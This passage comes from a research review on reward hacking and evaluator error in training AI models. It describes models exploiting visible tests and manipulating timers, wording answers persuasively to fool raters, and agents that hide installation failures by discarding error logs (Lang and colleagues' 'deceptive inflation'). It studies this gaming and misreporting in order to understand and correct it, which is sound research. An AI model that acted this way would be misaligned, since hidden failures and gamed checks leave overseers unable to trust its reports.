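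This scheme identifies the mistake well, but it misses a practical distinction between an agent that must know the proxy to exploit it and a policy shaped by training. Garrabrant suggests that keeping the proxy secret can sometimes defend against adversaries. Secrecy may work against the first, but it does little against training, because the rewards gradually reveal what the evaluator scores highly.

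To separate the two cases, a developer could give a trained policy a description of a new evaluator with a new flaw, before any further training. If the policy exploited the flaw immediately, it would be using information about the evaluator. If it did so only after many rewarded attempts, blind selection would be enough to explain it.

Models have become far more capable since Gao and colleagues' experiments. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites reports from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of frontier models exploiting visible tests, using cached answers and manipulating the timer that measured their performance. It also cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The survey calls this comparison suggestive but does not infer a general effect of scale from it.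 *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that learned to exploit the tests for its code. Its reward then rose sharply while its true performance fell below its starting level.

Tampering with a timer requires some understanding of how the evaluation works, so it fits even the narrow definition better than anything Gao and colleagues saw. The sharp break in the Llama experiment is weaker evidence, because amplifying a rare exploit would produce the same pattern. In most of these cases the evaluator is a program; later sections cover human evaluators.

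*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two regimes, whether or not the policy has goals. In the Goodhart regime, the policy shifts its effort towards whatever a fixed evaluator checks, and a better evaluator improves the outcome. In the Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the policy also produces outputs that are harder to assess. The paper presents the Campbell regime as conjecture, but the distinction suits evaluator errors. An answer that merely sounds confident belongs to the Goodhart regime, while one written so that its mistake is hard to find belongs to the Campbell regime.

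The table matches the errors to the forms under Garrabrant's definitions, and marks the cells where another reading is reasonable.

| Error | Kind | Form | Other readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclicks at a steady rate | exogenous | regressional (contested) | not Goodhart's law at all |
| Rare, enormous scoring errors at random | exogenous | regressional, with heavy tails | none, but taking the top score may not help |
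| Approval of a tone that accompanies quality | inducible | causal (contested) | regressional under selection alone; a cobra effect if the policy counts as an agent |
| Misjudgment of answers unlike those the reward model has seen | inducible | extremal | none |
| Approval of any answer with a trigger word | inducible | extremal (contested) | causal |
| Approval of wrong answers that persuade the evaluator | inducible | adversarial (contested) | causal or extremal if the form requires an agent with its own goal |
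| Approval of outputs copied from the checking program | inducible | adversarial (contested) | extremal if the policy found the trick by blind selection |

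## How do tone, framing and presentation make evaluators err?

In the experiments with flawed checkers, researchers chose the words that triggered a wrong verdict. People and language-model judges react to more ordinary features of an answer, such as a confident tone, agreement with their own views, length, formatting and persuasive argument. Because these features often accompany good answers and evaluators rarely have time to check everything, judging by them is a reasonable shortcut until training makes them common in wrong answers too.

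### More lenient or less discriminating

Suppose a rater approves 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones when they are plainly written, so Youden's J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.4. A confident tone might raise both rates by 15 points, to 85% and 45%, which makes her more lenient but leaves J at 0.4. Or it might raise both rates to 85%, in which case J is zero and she can no longer tell correct answers from wrong ones.

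In both cases, sounding confident raises the policy's scores, and false positives become more common. If confidence only makes the rater more lenient, a confident correct answer still scores higher than a confident wrong one, so training keeps favouring correct answers. But if confidence stops her from telling correct answers from wrong ones, a confident wrong answer scores as high as a confident correct one, and higher than a plain correct one.

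To tell these cases apart, a study has to vary the presentation of both correct and wrong answers and report the results for each separately. Several of the studies below don't do this.

### Confident tone

People who know a subject well can usually speak about it more confidently, so confidence is some evidence of knowledge. Evaluators can notice confidence at a glance, whereas checking a single fact can take minutes.

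Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors. The researchers also marked a sample of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rate.

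| Hidden instruction | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Highest possible J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the outputs that had the most. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that every error the crowdworkers marked was real. Even on that assumption, they would have caught only 9% of the wrong authoritative outputs, so they could barely tell these from correct ones. This doesn't prove that the tone was responsible, because their actual J for the other outputs may have been just as low. The models also wrote new outputs for each instruction, and the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers' figures come from only about 60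 outputs per instruction.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants each read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text, then answered whether the reasoning contained an error. The explanations had hedged, neutral and confident versions, which differed only in words such as "perhaps" and "without doubt". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones.

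These percentages appear to cover sound explanations as well as flawed ones, because participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed explanations alone. So the study shows that participants objected less to confident explanations, but doesn't establish that confidence made them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. Tone barely changed how much participants agreed with the judgment or trusted the model. A policy might therefore gain from sounding confident if developers ask raters to look for errors, but gain little if they ask only whether raters agree.

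*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured discrimination directly. Participants read exchanges from a puzzle task in which a helper tells a worker to place a piece and the worker replies, then decided whether to accept the worker's move. The four main conditions had 168 participants in total, and three of the conditions differed in the wording of the reply.

| Worker's reply | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | J |
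|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.01 |
| More detailed | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.22 |
| Hedged | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.37 |

The figures for wrong moves are calculated from the other two columns. With generic replies, participants accepted nearly four in five of both correct and wrong moves. With hedged replies, they did about as well as participants who could see the puzzle board, whose J was 0.35. Hedging reduced approval of correct moves somewhat and approval of wrong moves much more.

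Hedging every reply equally would probably not have this effect. Either the hedges appeared more often on wrong moves, or they made people look more closely. In an exploratory condition with 42 additional participants and replies the paper calls self-hedged, J was only 0.10.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests language-model judges by pairing a plain correct answer with a wrong one that sounds more convincing. One wrong answer calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death. A judge may pick this answer because of its tone, or because it would accept the myth however it was worded. Testing the same wrong answer in plain wording would separate the two explanations.

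*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measures how often a judge changes its verdict when an answer gains features such as an appeal to authority, extra words or an emotional tone. Averaged over twelve tests and corrected for chance changes, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14.0% of its verdicts, GPT-4o 8.7% and the median 2026 judge 9.7%, so newer judges were not clearly steadier than GPT-4o. These features can induce errors, but the averages don't show whether the judges became more lenient or worse at telling good answers from bad.

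### Agreement with the evaluator

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour an answer that agrees with a mistaken user because the raters share the mistake or because agreement feels supportive.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied sycophancy, meaning seeking human approval in unwanted ways. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers also did better, other things being equal.

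This analysis doesn't show whether the agreeing answers were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounted for whether the user's claim was valid, using three sets of human preferences, one from the same source as Sharma and colleagues' pairs. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preferring an answer that agrees with a correct user isn't an error, so a general preference for agreement overstates how much the data rewards flattery.

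Sharma and colleagues also compared true and false answers directly. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated three replies to a user who believed each one: a brief correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing replies strong, they took the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a preference model (their name for a reward model).

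The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 chose a reply that agreed with a user's misconception over a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Both corrections were equally true, so the model's errors depended on how well the truth was presented. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

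These results show that the crowdworkers distinguished poorly between convincing arguments on difficult topics, but they don't show that people reward agreement with *themselves*. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the beliefs, so a wish to be agreed with can't explain their choices.

Park and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing the effect of the evaluator's own view. Each explanation ended with a moral verdict that either matched or contradicted the label in a public collection of scenarios. Participants mostly agreed with the labels. After a sound explanation, their average agreement on a seven-point scale was 5.86 when the verdict matched the label and 2.54 when it contradicted the label.

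| Share of explanations in which participants reported an error | Verdict matches the label | Verdict contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Sound explanations | 4% | 27% |
| Flawed explanations (average of three kinds) | 46% | 69% |
| Difference | 42 points | 42 points |

Participants reported about 23 points more errors when they disagreed with an explanation's verdict, and the increase was the same for sound and flawed explanations. Agreement therefore made them more lenient but no worse at telling sound explanations from flawed ones. A policy could gain approval by reaching conclusions its raters already hold, though sound reasoning would still earn the same advantage. However, the verdict is part of an explanation's substance, and a reader may reasonably suspect the reasoning behind a conclusion that seems wrong.

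### Length and formatting

Longer answers often cover more, and evaluators can see an answer's length before reading it, but they have to read it all to find out whether the extra text adds anything. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers gave higher scores to longer outputs until repetition became a problem. Headings and lists can similarly suggest careful organisation.

Experts are susceptible too. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practising attorneys compare AI-written legal documents. The researchers used different prompts to produce three levels of quality, and the better document in a pair was almost always longer. In a follow-up, 12 attorneys reconsidered 300 pairs they had already judged. The researchers kept the better document and regenerated the weaker one to be longer by about as many words as it had been shorter. For example, a 1,400-word document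 paired with a better one of 2,000 words would be replaced by a version of about 2,600 words.

The attorneys had preferred the better document 70.3% of the time, and this fell to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues separate the two influences with a simple model, in which quality adds Q points to the better document's share and length adds or subtracts L points:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so the attorneys would choose the better document about 57% of the time if the lengths were equal. That is only slightly better than chance, and the 95% confidence interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2. In the original comparisons, the size of the difference in length had no clear effect, so the attorneys may have been responding mainly to which document was longer.

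Some of the preference for longer text may not be bias. Yang and colleagues point out that a longer legal document may contain more useful analysis, and that regenerating the weaker document may have improved it in ways other than length. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred clinical answers were systematically longer and that preference was negatively associated with ratings on safety-critical criteria. This is a correlation across existing answers, but it suggests that longer answers weren't preferred for being safer.

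Simple comparisons of length and score need the same caution when the judge is a language model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question that were scored by the same judge. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 higher and a rank 1.31 places better.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows that a correlation between length and score can be misleading as evidence of a bias toward long answers. For all six of its judges, longer answers to the same question scored higher, with a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. But one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's, and their average scores were nearly identical, at 0.868 and 0.875. The likely explanation is that an answer needs more words to meet more of a question's grading criteria, so the judges were rewarding completeness rather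 than wordiness.

Padding answers with text that adds nothing is a cleaner test of length bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) did this with a fixed piece of harmless, generic text and measured a length bias of 0.547 for a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for stronger MiniMax models.

The direction of the bias can also differ between judges. On padded answers, *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured length preferences of +0.24 to +0.44 for three judges, one of them a Llama model. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred shorter answers at −0.12. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. So Claude and GPT-4o distinguished useful length from filler, while the other three rewarded both.

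The strongest recent judges may no longer be biased by length on ordinary answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested GPT-6 on 1,135 pairs of answers that clearly differed in length. The longer answer was better in 49.9% of the pairs, and GPT-6 chose the longer answer in 49.4%. Its accuracy was similar when the worse answer was less than half as long as the better one (90.7%) and when it was more than twice as long (91.7%). So length seems to have affected neither its leniency nor its discrimination. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody had optimized these answers to exploit GPT-6.

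A judge can also score well on an ordinary test set while relying entirely on a cue. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges of answers about images, which tended to favour the more informative answer. That answer was wrong in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always chose the more informative answer would score similarly, with 68% on the original data and 50% on the balanced data. The judges could barely tell right answers from wrong ones even before the change, but their shortcut happened to work on the original data.

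### Persuasive argument

Tone and length can sway an evaluator who pays little attention. An argument can also sway one who reads closely, because it is normally sensible to change one's mind when given good reasons. This can lead to errors when the evaluator can't check the reasons or doesn't notice what the argument leaves out.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested how well humans and a language model could steer people toward right or wrong answers on quiz questions, most of which had a correct answer. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high after truthful persuasion as after deceptive persuasion when the persuader was human, and about 4.6 times as high when it was the model. For someone who would be right 80% of the time after truthful persuasion, this implies about 62% after deceptive persuasion by a person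 and 46% after deceptive persuasion by the model. The model was better at leading people both toward and away from the truth, so their answers depended more on which answer it argued for.

People can also follow bad advice that comes without an elaborate argument. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) showed people AI advice after they had given an initial answer. They changed their answers 79.8% of the time after plain directive advice and 75.4% after deliberately misleading advice. When the advice came as Socratic questions, they changed their answers 62.8% of the time, with little net improvement in accuracy.

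The strongest evidence of how persuasive current models are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a neutral chat.

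| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of people.

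In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and arrived almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typical length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in agreement well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Emphatic wording didn't explain the AI's lead, since it used fewer such words than the human persuaders did.

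Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This is evidence that participants lost the ability to discriminate, at least between true and false supporting claims.

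Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in belief and behaviour, and nobody in their experiments graded an answer. Policy positions have no answer key, so a change of opinion isn't in itself an error. They also told the models to persuade, and conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas a rater usually reads a finished response. The results therefore don't give a false positive rate for raters, but they show that a model can convince people by making more claims than they can check.

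Five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect on participants who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading gives little protection in training, because raters record their verdicts immediately after reading a response.

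## How does leaving information out make evaluators err?

Selective disclosure, or leaving out important facts, can mislead an evaluator even when a response contains no false statements or persuasive wording. Suppose a coding agent runs fifteen tests on its program, three fail, and its report reads "twelve tests passed". Someone who reads only the report will probably conclude that the program works. Reading more carefully would help with a padded answer, but not with this report, because it doesn't mention the failures.

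A trained policy can cause an evaluator to err by leaving information out of its report. If a program has three failures, an evaluator is more likely to reject it when the report mentions them.

Evaluators can also miss things because of their viewpoint. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle, so people rewarded it. AI agents now do much of their work in the background, where evaluators rarely look. A reward model can lack information too, as in a disputed experiment that the next section covers.

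### An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical model of this situation. The policy acts, and a series of events follows. The evaluator sees only some of them, for example the lines in a log file, and fills in the rest from a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each series of events that could have produced the log. The evaluator then judges the log by the true reward they expect:

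estimate = sum over possible events of (believed probability × true reward)

The evaluator compares two logs using the standard reward model's formula, with these estimates in place of the scores. The training algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns the evaluator's estimates, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. The policy then learns to produce logs that look good to the evaluator.

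The model describes an idealized evaluator who knows exactly what they want and calculates expected values correctly. Lang and colleagues think real evaluators would do at least as badly.

### Hiding the errors of a failed installation

In the main example, an agent sets up a computer. It first installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip, which always works and is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the chip. A successful CUDA installation is worth 10 points and a failed one −5. The agent can also add a short instruction to the installation command to discard any error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows only that the drivers were installed. The user dislikes hidden failures, so these are worth −6 instead of −5.

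A log that mentions only the drivers has two possible explanations. The agent may have stopped after installing them, for a total of 1 point, or it may have hidden a failure, for a total of −5. Let s be the user's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see this short log. Their estimate is then

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−5) = 1 − 6s

An honest log of a failed installation has an estimate of −4, its true value. At a suspicion of 50%, the short log has an estimate of −2, so hiding a failure looks better than admitting it. The two estimates are equal when s is 5/6, or about 83%, and hiding a failure lowers the estimate only if the user is more suspicious than that. The threshold would be lower if the user disliked hidden failures more. For example, it would be 50% if the extra penalty for hiding a failure were 5 points instead of 1.

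The table gives the average for three policies, all of which install the drivers first. For a given chance of success, the policy with the highest number in a column is the best by that column's standard.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy | True average | User's estimate, 50% suspicion | User's estimate, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
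| 50% | Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the best policy is to try it and log any errors. A user with 50% suspicion rewards hiding the errors instead, while a user with 90% suspicion rewards the best policy.

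When CUDA installs only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the drivers, but neither user rewards stopping. The less suspicious user again rewards hiding errors. To the more suspicious user, a short log looks like an attempt to hide something, so they reward trying CUDA and logging the errors, even though the installation usually fails. Lang and colleagues prove that no level of suspicion fixes this, because stopping always produces the short log, while trying CUDA with errors hidden produces it only when the installation fails and otherwise produces a log showing success.

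The calculation was checked by fitting a reward model to a simulated user's choices and working out the best policy for that reward model. The policy's switch from hiding errors to logging them came at exactly the predicted level of suspicion. This confirms the arithmetic, but the test involved no real users or language models.

### Two ways to go wrong

Lang and colleagues define the *overestimation error* of an outcome as the amount by which the evaluator's estimate exceeds the outcome's true reward, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the estimate falls short of the true reward, or zero if it doesn't. When rewards and estimates can only be 0 or 1, an overestimation error is a false positive and an underestimation error is a false negative.

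They then compare a trained policy with a truly optimal one and name two failures.

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the trained policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average estimate. In the first half of the table, hiding errors has an average overestimation error of 1.5 at 50% suspicion, compared with 0 for logging them, and its estimate is 4.5 instead of 3.5.
- *Overjustification* means that the trained policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true reward. In the second half, a user with 90% suspicion underestimates stopping by 5.4 points. Trying CUDA and logging the errors removes this error, but costs 3.5 points of true reward.

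Overjustification is less obviously bad, because it gives the evaluator a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Another of their examples can produce either failure. An agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default the log reports only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can turn on detailed logging, but the user finds the long output annoying. If the user assumes a short log means success, training teaches the agent to skip NumPy and get credit for installing it. If the user assumes a short log means NumPy is missing, training teaches the agent to produce the annoying output.

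A policy can be "deceptive" without intending anything. Under the definition Lang and colleagues use, deception means systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and higher reward counts as such an outcome. Selection alone can produce this, as it can produce persuasive wrong answers.

### The theorem

Their main theorem concerns policies trained in this way, and it depends on several assumptions:

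- The events completely determine what the evaluator sees, with no randomness.
- The evaluator's belief depends only on what they see, and they compare outcomes by expected true reward.
- The training algorithm has unlimited comparisons and assumes that the evaluator saw everything.
- Training finds a policy with the highest possible average estimate.

If the trained policy is not truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy doesn't also have the highest average estimate, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with that optimal policy.

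The proof is short. For any policy,

average estimate − average true reward = average overestimation − average underestimation

The trained policy has a higher average estimate and a lower average true reward than the optimal policy, so the left side is larger for the trained policy. The right side must be larger too, so the trained policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation with a higher estimate is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true reward is called overjustification.

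The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they happen or how severe they are. It also covers direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The size of the evaluator's errors alone doesn't show whether a policy is good. In one of Lang and colleagues' constructed cases, the best action looks identical to a disastrous one, so the evaluator rates both poorly. Training settles on a decent action that looks identical to a slightly worse one. The evaluator underestimates the chosen action, which is still worse than the best one.

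Sometimes no consistent preference between the results an evaluator sees would make training pick the best action. Suppose the best action usually looks the same as a mediocre one but occasionally leads to a visibly different result. If the evaluator prefers the shared appearance, training picks the mediocre action, which produces it every time. If the evaluator prefers the other result, training picks whichever action leads straight to it.

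### Should silence count as bad news?

Users who are suspicious of missing information can make hiding it unprofitable. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who has data about a product's quality and can report or conceal any of it, but cannot misreport it, for example because the law forbids false advertising. He earns a commission, and the buyer decides how much to purchase. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", or assuming that any withheld information is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to reveal everything.

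Suppose that a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and that buyers at first take silence to mean average quality, which is 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 do better by revealing their quality. Buyers learn that silent sellers have a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 reveal theirs too. The average among silent sellers falls to 1.5, sellers with a 2 reveal theirs, and only sellers with a 1 have no reason to reveal it. Economists call this process unravelling. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, credit the argument to several authors, including Sanford Grossman, who published a version in the same year as Milgrom.

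If evaluators reasoned like these buyers, an agent would gain nothing by hiding a failure. But the installation example breaks one of Milgrom's conditions. An agent that sensibly stopped after installing the drivers can't show this in the log, so a fully suspicious user treats it like one that hid a failure. If the system recorded every attempt, a short log could only come from an agent that stopped, and in this example training would select the best policy at either chance of success. In the NumPy example, the agent can prove its success, but only by producing output that the user dislikes. Suspicion does the least harm when an honest policy can easily show that it hid nothing.

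Silence is also ambiguous if the evaluator doesn't know whether there is anything to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests of a product are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive test. Some information always stays hidden, even if buyers reason perfectly. Similarly, a rater reading a chatbot's answer often can't tell whether the model left out an awkward fact or there wasn't one.

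### How sceptical people really are

Jin and colleagues tested the theory in a 45-round laboratory game with 324 participants. In each round, a sender received a whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or withheld it. Senders could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses and receivers for more accurate ones, so by the argument above, only senders with a 1 should withhold the number.

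Senders disclosed about 95% of the 4s and 5s but withheld most of the 2s. Withholding low numbers was profitable because receivers guessed too high when senders disclosed nothing. When asked, receivers correctly said that senders almost never disclosed a 1, but they underestimated how often senders disclosed higher numbers, especially 2s and 3s. They therefore overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or 3. Many people who profitably withheld low numbers as senders still guessed too high as receivers.

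Feedback made a large difference. Jin and colleagues compared three versions of the game.

| Version | Did behaviour reach the predicted full disclosure? |
|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | no |
| Roles change at random, no feedback | no |
| Roles change at random, true number revealed after every round | yes, eventually |

Near the end of the session, participants in the second version also learned how often senders had disclosed each number overall. This didn't make their behavior fully match the prediction either, which suggests that feedback has to be direct, immediate or repeated to work.

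Other evidence is mixed. Jin and colleagues cite earlier laboratory markets in which sellers disclosed roughly as the theory predicts, although buyers in some of those markets competed in auctions, which may have affected the results. Outside the laboratory, they report that most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, and that lower-ranked MBA programmes are less likely to display their rankings. Film studios tend to withhold weaker films from critics before release, and audiences don't seem to fully infer that these films are weaker.

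The participants in these studies weren't grading AI models, but raters probably resemble those who got no feedback, because raters usually don't find out whether a response left out something important. Raters may be at a greater disadvantage, since the participants knew that every sender had a number. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after people have experienced the outcome, because a policy has less influence over judgments of past events than over predictions.

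### If the evaluator knows the policy

In the installation example, the user's suspicion stays the same whatever the agent does, whereas a better-informed user would adjust it. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knows the exact policy and how the environment works, and updates their beliefs correctly, their average estimate equals the average true reward for every policy. For example, if a user knows that the agent always tries CUDA and hides errors, a short log can only mean a hidden failure. If the installation succeeds half the time, the user's average estimate is (11 − 5) / 2 = 3, which is correct.

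Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. Even if they held, the result concerns a policy's average, while training reinforces single responses. Suppose an agent nearly always logs its errors but sometimes stops after the drivers. A user who knows this will correctly assume that most short logs mean the agent stopped, and will give them an estimate close to 1. An occasional hidden failure would get nearly the same estimate, while an honestly logged failure would get −4. Training would then make hidden failures more common until the user noticed the change.

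### If the training algorithm knows the evaluator's beliefs

Developers could also correct for the evaluator's beliefs during training. In the NumPy example, Python is worth 1 point and a working NumPy installation another 5, for a total of 6. A user who sees the short log and believes there is a 90% chance that the installation silently succeeded estimates the value at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. Given this probability, an algorithm that infers from unambiguous logs that Python alone is worth 1 can recover the true value of a successful installation as (5.5 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 6. It then learns the best policy, which is to install NumPy with default logging.

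This doesn't always work. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent chose to discard error messages. If the user thinks both cases are equally likely, their comparisons show only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 points on average. A reward of 10 for both fits the comparisons perfectly. So does a reward of 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors discarded, and an algorithm that chose this second reward would teach the agent to hide its errors.

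Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity*. In their notation, Γ turns rewards for single states, such as "CUDA installed", into totals for whole series of events, and B turns these totals into the evaluator's estimates. The ambiguity consists of every set of totals that Γ can produce and that B turns into zero for every log. Adding such a set to the true totals leaves every comparison unchanged, so no amount of data can rule out the altered totals. The comparisons determine the true totals, up to a constant, only if every total in the ambiguity is zero.

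In four test cases with a simulated user, ordinary RLHF always led to the wrong policy. Training with the correction found the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors because of the ambiguity. One of the three successes came by luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too. In another constructed case, some rewards that fit the comparisons perfectly lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

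The algorithm also has to know the evaluator's beliefs accurately. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred rewards, but how small it must be depends on the situation. If the user in the NumPy example gives silent success a probability of only 10%, their estimate for the short log is 1.5. An algorithm that assumed 5% would infer 11 points for a working installation instead of 6.

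People also don't assign probabilities to every possible series of events inside a computer. Lang and Forré therefore suggest modelling beliefs about features, such as whether the robot hand grasped the ball. If developers knew that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped it, they could attribute the approval to grasping instead of to what the hand actually did. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about what they see are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

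Nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about, so Lang and Forré show that a model of the evaluator can be inexact as long as it is rich enough to represent the true one and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large AI models but haven't tested this in practice. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) objects that methods which model the evaluator's beliefs need either a known correct answer for the task or measurable beliefs, and open-ended conversations often provide neither.

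## Does ordinary training on human feedback teach models to mislead their evaluators?

Evaluators react to tone, length and persuasive argument, and a policy trained with a deliberately flawed checker often learns to trigger the flaw. Neither finding shows that ordinary training on human feedback makes a model better at misleading people. People might recognize the tricks that fool a reward model, or correct answers might earn more approval than persuasive wrong ones. Testing this requires a realistic reward, tasks with known answers, and people to judge the model's answers from before and after training. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, and other researchers have since disputed it.

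### Approval without improvement

One of their two tasks was the programming task described earlier. In the other, a model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the QuALITY dataset. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The true reward was 1 if it chose the correct answer, which three to five people had established without a time limit.

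The researchers used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. They trained the reading model twice, once with a *task-specific* reward model that learned from people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question, and once with a *general* one that learned from 38,716 comparisons by Arena users. The programming model received a reward of 1 if its code passed the two easiest tests.

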